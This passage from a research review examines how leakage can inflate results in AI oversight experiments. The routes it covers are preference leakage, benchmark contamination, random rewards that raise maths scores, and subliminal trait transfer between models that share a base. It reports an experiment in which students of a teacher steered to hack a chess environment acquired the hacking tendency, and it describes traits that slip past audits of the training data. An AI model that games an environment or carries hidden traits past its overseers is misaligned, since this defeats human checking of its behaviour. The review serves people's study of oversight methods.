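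With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude typically raised the win rate by more than ten points. But students trained on the critic's own responses, without any feedback, did as well or better. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, feedback added little or nothing.

In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues report results for Mistral 7B. Feedback from GPT-4 added 14.4 points over supervised training on GPT-3.5's responses with DPO, and at most 3.4 with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. They suspect that their limited computing budget reduced PPO's gains. Supervised training on GPT-4's responses gained roughly 20 points.

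They suggest that the student's own responses limit what it can learn from feedback. If none of them is as good as a typical GPT-4 response, the critic can only choose the best of these weaker responses. The base model also mattered. Mistral reached a win rate of 68.5% even when trained on preferences between Llama 7B's responses, while Llama reached only 47.6% when trained on preferences between Mistral's.

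Preference leakage complicates these results, because Sharma and colleagues always used the critic as the final evaluator. They did this to favour AI feedback, since the student would be graded on the preferences it had trained on. Li and colleagues' later measurements suggest that this choice favoured supervised training more. Leakage was 23.6% for students that had copied the judge's text and 5.2% for those that had only received its preferences. For Mistral, supervised training on GPT-4's responses scored about six points higher than AI feedback, and leakage could explain a gap of that size. With an evaluator unrelated to GPT-4, AI feedback might have scored as well or better.

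The finding that feedback adds little when GPT-4 is also the teacher is more reliable, because both students in that comparison had trained on GPT-4's text. It also supports the main warning that a comparison that changes both the training method and the source of the training signal cannot show which one helped.

Other work shows that feedback can help without a stronger critic. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), AI feedback improved on supervised training even when the critic was no larger than the student. According to Google DeepMind's slides on the work, both were PaLM 2 XS, a small version of its language model. This result does not contradict Sharma and colleagues, whose argument concerns the gap between the critic and whoever wrote the first-step responses, not between the critic and the student. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) likewise argues that a more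 capable model does not necessarily give much better feedback.

GPT-4 is far stronger than the seven-billion-parameter student it gives feedback to, which is the reverse of the case that matters for oversight. Gains from such feedback are not evidence that a weak supervisor could improve a strong student.

### Test questions in feedback data

Feedback datasets can also contain test questions. UltraFeedback, the source of Li and colleagues' prompts, includes every question from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) disclose this in *UltraFeedback*. They wanted prompts that would bring out truthfulness, and noted that TruthfulQA's reference answers make it easier for GPT-4 to judge the responses.

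A student trained on UltraFeedback has seen the TruthfulQA questions along with GPT-4's ratings of several answers to each. If GPT-4 used the reference answers to produce those ratings, they gave the student information about the ground truth through its judge. A high TruthfulQA score would then partly reflect that the student had learned which answers to these questions count as truthful, and would be much weaker evidence of its honesty elsewhere.

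Cui and colleagues removed 48 examples that overlapped with other test sets, including AlpacaEval, and advised users to check the data against their own tests, but not everyone did. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, a discussion of a public leaderboard, Nathan Lambert (posting as natolambert) pointed out that the developers of Zephyr-7b-beta, a popular open model, had trained it on the dataset. He expected this to raise the model's TruthfulQA score unrealistically, but did not measure the effect. His book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists similar overlaps between other training sets and tests of programming, mathematics and safety.

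The boost from leaked data may be smaller than expected, or absent. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that about 5,000 prompts in its preference data might overlap with RewardBench, a test for models that score responses. The version trained without the affected pairs scored higher on RewardBench than the contaminated one. The paper suggests that the preferences in those pairs may have disagreed with the ones RewardBench rewards. Seeing a test question in training helps only if the feedback attached to it favors the answer the test counts as correct.

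UltraFeedback's TruthfulQA ratings probably helped models trained on them, but only a direct comparison would show how much. Developers could train the same model on the original data and on a cleaned version, then compare the two TruthfulQA scores. YodelJudo's *TruthfulQA contamination* mentions cleaned versions from Allen AI and Argilla.

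## Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Experimenters can test how much of a gain comes from the feedback by rewarding a model's answers at random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must come from what the model already knew, from the training procedure or from the way the test works. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this on mathematics problems and found that one model gained almost three-quarters as much from random rewards as from correct ones.

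### Rewards decided by a coin toss

The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba that specialises in mathematics. The standard reward is the same as in the verified-answer arm of Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment: 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each solution against the whole group that the model wrote for the same problem:

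advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. With random rewards, a wrong solution is as likely to get a positive advantage as a correct one.

Shao and colleagues compared five kinds of reward on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The model solved 49.4% of them before training.

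| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

Setting the probability of a random reward anywhere from 0.1% to 70% affected how fast the score rose, but the eventual gain was similar. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards, and some got worse.

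Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that random rewards, assigned by coin flip, carry no information about which answers are correct. With the same coin flips, training would proceed identically even if the answer key were replaced. The proof requires that nobody uses the answer key to decide when to stop training or which run to keep.

### Completing problems from memory

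In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. To test this, they gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often a model reproduced the rest exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC, a US school contest | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
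| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The two tests at the bottom were too recent to be in Qwen2.5's pretraining data, and Qwen2.5 had no advantage on them. In one example, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, word for word and gave the correct answer, 7.

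Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, compared with 72.2% of the complete ones. Wu and colleagues contrast this with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but that model solved only 1.6% of the complete problems in the same set-up. Its instruction-tuned version is a fairer comparison. It solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones, so its accuracy fell by about two-thirds, while Qwen's fell by about a quarter.

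The test is good evidence that the problems were in Qwen's training data, but it does not show how the model produced the answers. Qwen may have recalled the answers, or it may have recalled the rest of each question and then solved it.

### Arithmetic problems made after the model

To test whether random rewards would work without contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. It starts with the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build an expression with *i* steps, it takes one expression with *j* steps and another with *i* − 1 − *j*, and joins them with a randomly chosen addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, which counts as the remaining step. The program produced 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps.

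Searching the training data for overlapping text cannot provide the same assurance as generating new problems. Alibaba has not published the data, a search can miss reworded or translated problems, and a match alone doesn't show any effect on the score. With generated problems, the experimenter does not need to know what the model trained on. A five-step expression has six numbers and five operations, so whole numbers alone allow 101⁶ × 4⁵ combinations, or about a million billion, for each arrangement of brackets. The largest Qwen models trained on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so their training data could have contained only a tiny fraction of these expressions. The model has certainly practised arithmetic, but it is very unlikely to have seen these answers.

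Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, with separate experiments for five-step and ten-step problems. Because the answers often have many decimal places, they gave partial credit for close answers. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on five-step problems and none on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

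Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. The experiment supports this, but it changed the task as well as removing the contamination. The new task was long calculations with decimals, where a model has less to gain from setting out its solutions better than it could have on word problems.

### A starting score that was too low

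Much of the gain on MATH-500 was available without training, by removing the chat template, which is the fixed text that developers wrap around a user's message. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model and had not learned to work with a template. Wu and colleagues found that it solved 50.6% of the problems with the template and 72.2% without it. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised the model's score from 49.4% to 70.8%, about the level the untrained model reaches without the template, and correct rewards raised it to 78.5%.

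Other changes to the prompt had similar effects. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that a prompt unrelated to the task improved the score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least outperform methods that need no training, such as showing the untrained model a few worked examples.

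The low starting score explains why the model had so much room to improve, but not why rewards assigned by coin toss moved it towards its better behaviour. It also doesn't explain how the untrained model could reach 72.2%. The partial-prompt test suggests that memory was part of the reason.

### Evidence for memorised answers

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this memory inside the model. They first measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on rewards for incorrect answers, its perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 but rose on the full text of problems and answers. In Llama and OLMo, both rose.

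Yan and colleagues then copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the accuracy this restored. Recovery stayed high through layers 18–20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18–20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could raise or lower scores on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in this circuit. Llama showed no comparable pattern.

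The neuron experiment is the strongest part of this evidence because it changes the suspected cause directly. But Yan and colleagues counted as leaked every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, including any it got right because it had learned to format its answer.

Scores also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, where Yan and colleagues found no memorisation. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers think these gains may come from better formatting or abilities the model already had, so even on their account memorisation is not the only cause.

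### Evidence for amplified habits

Shao and colleagues' explanation is that training strengthens habits from pretraining. Their main example is code reasoning. Before training, 65% of Qwen's solutions contained Python code, although the model could not run it. These solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of solutions contained code.

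If only the share of solutions with code had changed, the score would have risen to about 59.5%, which would account for less than half of the observed gain. An experiment without training suggests that using code has a larger effect. Making every solution begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen's score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, which may help explain why the two models respond so differently to random rewards.

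Random rewards do not obviously reinforce a common habit, because most of the penalised solutions show it too. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in 2025, but their February 2026 revision attributes the effect to clipping. This rule in GRPO limits how far training can change a token's probability in one round, in these experiments to about 20% in either direction. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore raise such a token's probability again after a fall, but can never lower it after a rise. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it gets no such advantage.

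Experiments have given conflicting results on whether clipping matters. Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain without it, although some runs did well by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model and found that scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But the ordinary signal averages zero when rewards are random, so a small correction that always pushes in the same direction could still have more effect.

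If training amplifies habits, its effect should depend on what the model practises. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied chat prompts. They report that narrow training can improve performance in the subject practised if the model already tends to answer correctly, while broad training makes its outputs more random and weakens its abilities. The two sets also differed greatly in size, so subject may not be the only reason for the different results.

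Mao and colleagues provide the best evidence for a cause other than memorised answers. They used checkpoints of OLMo-2 and newly generated word problems similar to school arithmetic. At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of these problems. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added only 4.3. They also used a slightly later checkpoint, from after the developers had begun training the model on selected, more task-focused text. This checkpoint initially solved 13.5% of the problems, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

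The eight runs behind that average differed widely. Four reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have finished, on average, close to where they started. The effect was also unstable at later checkpoints. Across twelve checkpoints from this stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The score of the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, all the scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Recalled answers cannot explain the rise, because the training prompts contained no questions to recall. As Mao and colleagues also suggest, the model may have become better at writing out a solution in the expected form.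 But the 68.5% is not typical, and identifying that run required an answer key.

### Evidence for general model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. With random rewards, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500, while the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination does not account for the effect. The Qwen result suggests that contamination is not enough on its own. The Llama result is weaker evidence, because they say that both Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500.

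Their theory considers a group of *G* solutions, of which *n* are correct. Correct rewards would lift the correct solutions above the group average by a certain total. Random rewards reduce that total by an average of

*n*(*G* − *n*) / *G*

With 16 solutions, the loss is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. But this loss equals the benefit correct rewards would have provided. A strong model loses less because it had less to gain, so the formula can explain why its training is steadier but not why its score rises.

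Chen and colleagues also argue that a strong model writes fewer wrong solutions, so fewer are rewarded by accident. Mao and colleagues tested whether this was enough to explain the gains by training two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same solutions with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. With another set of solutions, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. Both checkpoints received the same accidental rewards, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

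### What remains disputed

None of these studies measures how much of the 21.4-point gain came from memory, formatting or other habits. These causes can overlap, since a model that learns to set out its solutions properly may then recall more answers. For Qwen on MATH-500, contamination is well established and probably accounts for much of the high score the model can reach. Its contribution to the rise during training is less clear, because the untrained model already reaches that score without the template.

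The results on new problems also conflict. Wu and colleagues found no lasting gain from random rewards, while Mao and colleagues found large gains in some runs. The two studies used different models and kinds of problems. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the word problems and OLMo-2 on the long calculations, with many runs of each, would help show which difference matters. The role of clipping needs a similar test with many runs, because results without clipping vary so much between runs.

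### How a weak supervisor can appear to succeed

Suppose the coin tosses in Shao and colleagues' experiment were a weak supervisor's verdicts. The student trained on them scored 70.8%, and a student trained with correct rewards scored 78.5%, which is the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) depends on the floor, as it does in debate training.

| Floor | Floor score | PGR of random rewards |
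|---|---|---|
| A supervisor that cannot solve any of the problems | 0% | 0.90 |
| Untrained student with the default prompt | 49.4% | 0.74 |
| Untrained student without the chat template | 72.2% | −0.22 |

The exact value in the last row is uncertain because it combines scores from two research groups. But the same result can look like excellent supervision or none at all, depending on which score is used as the floor. The usual choice, the supervisor's own score, makes the supervision look most effective.

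A supervisor that is often wrong can also get credit for what the student could already do. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. From a starting score of 4.8%, the noisy rewards produced 95% of the gain that clean rewards did. But Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model solves 67.6% of the problems without a chat template. From that starting score, the noisy rewards produced only about 54% of the gain, although the two groups' test settings may differ.

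Some of that gain is probably real, because rewards that are right on 60% of questions still favour correct answers. In theory, random errors slow learning in proportion to

1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

which is 0.2 here. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards. Tolerance of a poor supervisor can therefore be a property of the student, and an experiment with a single Qwen model could mistake it for a property of the oversight method.

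AI feedback and debate training are more exposed to this problem than weak-to-strong training on yes-or-no labels. In reinforcement learning, the student practises its own solutions, so even useless rewards can strengthen what it already does well. Random yes-or-no labels would teach the student to guess. Pretraining leakage still affects weak-to-strong training, but the labels must contain some information for the student to identify the task. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 debate experiment is partly protected because it uses the judge-only student as its floor. Any gain that does not depend on the quality of the rewards should appear in both arms and largely cancel out. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends adding an arm with random or otherwise uninformative rewards, which would measure such a gain directly.

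Contamination may also have affected the harder maths test in Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong study, which used AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Wu and colleagues gave that study's student model, Qwen3-4B-Base, 60% of each problem, and it completed 5 of the 30 from 2024 and none from 2025. A student that remembers a problem may also remember its answer and could then recognise a correct solution without learning anything from its supervisor. Separate PGRs for the two years could help show whether this happened, though with only 30 problems a year the comparison would be rough.

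## Traits passed through unrelated data between models with a shared base

Training data can give a student model a specific trait even when nobody can find anything related to that trait in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues called this subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

### The owl experiment

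The supervisor in these experiments is usually called the teacher because it writes the student's training text. It is a language model instructed to love owls. The experimenters ask it to continue lists of numbers, and they discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. The student is a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction. The experimenters train it on the numbers and then ask for its favourite animal.

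In the original study, a student based on GPT-4.1 nano went from naming owls as its favorite animal 12% of the time to more than 60%. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, preferences for only four animals transferred. The preference for owls did not transfer from a GPT-4.1 teacher to a Qwen student.

### Why the starting weights matter

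Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the difference. Suppose a teacher and student start with the same weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a small training step moves the teacher towards some trait. If a small training step then moves the student towards the teacher's outputs, whatever the inputs, the student's weights do not move away from the teacher's and normally move towards them. The student therefore also moves towards the trait, even if the inputs are unrelated to it.

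The argument is short when the student minimises squared error. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let the matrix *J* describe how much each output on the training inputs changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, and a student step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between the two changes is

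Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

It is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs the student trains on.

An invented model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0. Its number output is *a* + *b* and its liking for owls is *b*. The teacher's *b* rises to 0.1, so its number output does too. Training a student to match that output raises both of the student's weights to 0.05, because both affect the output equally. The student's liking for owls is now 0.05, half the teacher's. If the student were built differently, its liking for owls might be −*b*, and the same training would lower it to −0.05.

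The theorem covers a single training step near the shared starting weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee that a whole training run will keep moving the student toward the teacher once the teacher is far from those weights. The theorem also does not rule out transfer between models with different starting weights.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) followed a full training run in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise the digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10%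 for guessing.

The student's training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time, but the average overlap was tiny, with a cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. Removing this overlap from every step reduced accuracy to 10%, although the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well. Most of what the student learned about digits therefore came from this very weak but persistent overlap.

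### Matching and differing base models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compares base models in the most detail. It uses small open models, mainly 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia, that differ in starting weights, pretraining data or both. Students trained on a biased teacher's numbers, while control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. A run counted as transfer if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

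| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia: different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
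| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so it does not require a shared base. But a shared base makes transfer far stronger, and a shared model family is not an adequate substitute. Transfer was much weaker between two Pythia models that started with identical weights and were trained on the same text in a different order than between two copies of one finished model.

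The medians leave out runs without clear transfer, so they overstate transfer in the weaker rows. A few runs between different models produced large gains, up to 61 points when both starting weights and data order differed. In Pythia, the strongest of these cases often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

The results changed when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. The student wrote continuations of ordinary documents, and Tang and colleagues removed any that mentioned the teacher's preferred animal. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The 160-million-parameter Pythia passed it to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters, the direction that matters when a weak model supervises a stronger one.

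The teacher's probabilities are a less hidden channel because they include probabilities for animal names even when no animal appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training signal. There was then almost no transfer from the 160-million-parameter model to one with 410 million, but some remained between copies of the same model.

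Filtered answers to ordinary instructions can also pass a preference to an unrelated model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that later investigation found faint traces of the preference in such answers, and that people and language models can often spot these traces. This is therefore more a failure of filtering than a case of transfer without visible clues.

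### A direction in the student's activations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, examined the student's activations, the values a model computes as it processes text, to find what the student learns. They took the teacher's average activations under an instruction to love an animal and subtracted its average activations under a neutral instruction. The difference, called a steering vector, is a direction that can be added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They also measured how training on the numbers had shifted the student's activations.

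The teacher's and student's directions grew more alike during training. To test whether this caused the preference, Blank and colleagues added the student's direction to the untrained model, which then favoured the animal. Resetting the trained student's activations along that direction removed more than half of its preference. When they instead removed the teacher's direction while the teacher wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference.

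The account also predicts which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, students acquired a preference more strongly when its direction had changed the untrained model's preference more (rank correlation 0.75). The direction had no effect for four animals, and students did not acquire those preferences. Blank and colleagues attribute the failure of transfer between model families to differences in how models represent the same concept. In their test, steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers generated by a Qwen teacher with that trait.

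A single direction does not seem to explain more complex cases. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated instructions. They removed answers containing words about counting or spelling, then trained the student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best steering vector they could find, applied at one layer, reached only 48.8%.

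In the same study, a teacher steered to hack a chess environment wrote number sequences. Students trained on its probabilities for those numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The rank sets the size of the addition. They found the strongest transfer at middle ranks and none when they trained all the weights.

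Feng and colleagues showed that this pattern came from using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank 1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. A data set that seems harmless in a small trial may therefore pass on a trait in a larger one.

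Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the prompt, which matters for anyone testing a student. In one experiment, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time when the test used the same system prompt as training, but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

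### Related traits and images

Testing only for the teacher's exact trait can also miss a change. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers with the same base, using 30 different preferences in each of 30 settings. In 75.3% of cases, the probability of some other answer rose more, relative to its starting value, than that of the teacher's preferred answer. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 56.4% of cases, an answer from the same group as the teacher's trait, such as a similar colour or a related animal, rose more than the trait did.

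A preference learned from numbers can affect pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) took a model that handles both text and images and trained copies of it only on number sequences. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated images moved towards the teacher's trait. When a student of a cat-preferring teacher interpreted prompts for an image generator, requests for a favourite cute creature produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Colours and art styles hardly changed.

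The students had mostly learned the topic, not the teacher's attitude to it. Students of a cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. An overseer who knew that the teacher disliked something could therefore wrongly predict the effect on the student.

### Looking for the trait in the student

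Using a model to inspect the training data does not solve the problem. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared the original model's activations on numbers from a teacher biased toward an animal with its activations on ordinary numbers, and found no sign of the animal in the difference. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a trait hidden in the training signal can still be visible in the finished student, but concluded that blocking the trait requires knowing what it is.

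Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, developed a method that does not need this knowledge. One teacher writes several data sets for different tasks, and each trains a separate copy of the base model. A trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills needed for each task vary. If Δ̄ is the average weight change and *S* measures how the changes vary between data sets, the suspected trait lies along

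*S*⁻¹Δ̄

which gives most weight to changes that are consistent. Exaggerating this direction makes the student mention the trait in unrelated answers, so a person can identify it. Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences this way and removed them with almost no loss of task performance.

The method always returns some direction, so someone has to judge whether it represents an unwanted trait or a useful skill. It also needs varied data from the same teacher, which an oversight experiment on one task would not have. Amjith and colleagues identified nearly every student's trait from that student's weight changes alone, by checking which words the changes made more likely. Both methods have so far dealt mainly with simple preferences, which are easier to recognise than, say, a tendency to approve flawed arguments.

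### Tests with preference labels and rewards

Two studies replaced the teacher's text with signals of the kind used in oversight. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), the student wrote five continuations of each number list. A judge from the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored each continuation by how much more likely it became when the judge was instructed to love a certain animal. The highest- and lowest-scoring continuations became the preferred and rejected answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

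The researchers also trained students with the labels reversed. Students trained on the original labels favoured the judge's animal more than students trained on the reversed labels did on 82% of questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas. Even a judge's choices between two answers can therefore pass its preference to a student that shares its base model.

The design isolates the judge's bias by subtracting a neutral judge's scores, a step that ordinary judging does not include. When Magistrali and colleagues had the judge choose between two answers in the usual way, with only an instruction to love the animal, the students did not move in the expected direction. Results were mixed when the judge had acquired the preference through training.

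In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, small Llama and Qwen students wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The reward was the likelihood a judge assigned to each list, with nothing subtracted. The study compared pairs of runs whose judges preferred different animals. When the judges came from the student's own base model, traits transferred in 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of text and animals. Giving both runs the average of the two judges' scores removed the transfer in the two cases tested.

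The effects were small. The largest changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 18%, and there was only weak evidence that students named different animals in their answers. Judges that favored harsh or rude answers changed how some Qwen students described themselves, but shifted the students' implied choices by at most about one percentage point.

None of the 46 combinations with judges from the other model family showed clear transfer, and neither did any of the 16 with larger judges, including some from the student's own family. These judges' scores still reflected their favourite animals, but they favoured different lists, which did not push the student the same way. Small effects may have gone undetected, but this is the most direct evidence that a difference in size or origin weakens transfer through AI feedback.

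### Which oversight experiments are exposed

When a supervisor and student share a base model, the student may acquire traits from the supervisor's labels even if an audit of the labels finds nothing wrong. The experiments with numbers, preference labels and rewards support this for simple preferences. Extending it to traits that matter more in oversight, such as a supervisor's leniency towards a certain kind of mistake, is an inference. The transfer of letter counting and chess hacking makes that inference plausible, but those students trained on text or token probabilities, not on verdicts.

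Subliminal learning is the greatest concern when the supervisor and student share a base model, which most weak-to-strong studies avoid. Burns and colleagues used supervisors and students from one family but of different sizes, as did Anthropic with its two Qwen models. EleutherAI's pair differed in both size and family. Tang and colleagues found transfer from a small model to larger ones, which is a reason for some caution. But their students learned either from number sequences, which usually had little effect between models of different sizes, or from the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, whereas a label for a yes-or-no question covers only two answers. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to explain much of the PGR in these studies, though none of them tested for it.

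Traits are more likely to pass through AI feedback when the judge is a copy of the student. The risk is also higher under the plan to have each generation of models help train the next, if developers make the new model by further training the old one's base. A new model pretrained from scratch has a different base, even if the company and most of the data are the same.

The preference leakage experiments include both models with different bases and models with a shared base. GPT-4o and Mistral have different bases, so leakage between them more likely came through the style and formatting that Mistral students picked up from GPT-4o. But in the inheritance tests, one Mistral model wrote the training data for another, so hidden signals in the data could have added to the effect of visible features such as style. The preference leakage score cannot separate the two effects.

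The effect on a reported result depends on which trait the student picks up. A preference for a particular animal would not change the student's accuracy on mathematics problems marked against reference answers. But a skill that the supervisor learned from ground truth could raise the student's score on a task the labels never covered, and the experimenter might mistake this for generalisation from the labels.

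## Which controls separate oversight gains from leakage

No control closes all four routes of leakage. Some remove a leak, while others only measure it. In the table, "earlier exposure" covers both pretraining leakage and contamination.

| Control | Student's earlier exposure to the task | Supervisor and student from one family | Ground truth in the experimenters' decisions | Judge already knows the answer |
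|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answering alone | misses | misses | misses | detects, unless the debate itself jogs the judge's memory |
| Random or shuffled supervision | detects gains that need no correct labels | misses | detects gains from picking the best run, if both arms pick in the same way | misses |
| Tasks made after training | removes contamination, misses practice on similar tasks | misses | misses | removes recalled answers, misses answers the judge can work out |
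| Supervisor from another family | misses | reduces | misses | misses |
| Sealed labels with a fixed stopping rule | misses | misses | removes | misses |
| Entirely new datasets | misses, unless they appeared after training | misses | detects | misses |
| Similarity reported | misses | detects | misses | misses |

The models cannot have seen tasks made after their training, though they may have seen similar ones. An entirely new dataset is one that played no part in developing the method, like the maths and code data in Anthropic's transfer test. The models may still have seen it in pretraining.

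The experimenters keep the labels hidden in a separate program that returns one score at the end. They also decide beforehand when training will stop because, as Kenton and colleagues note, a developer without labels could not search for the best stopping point.

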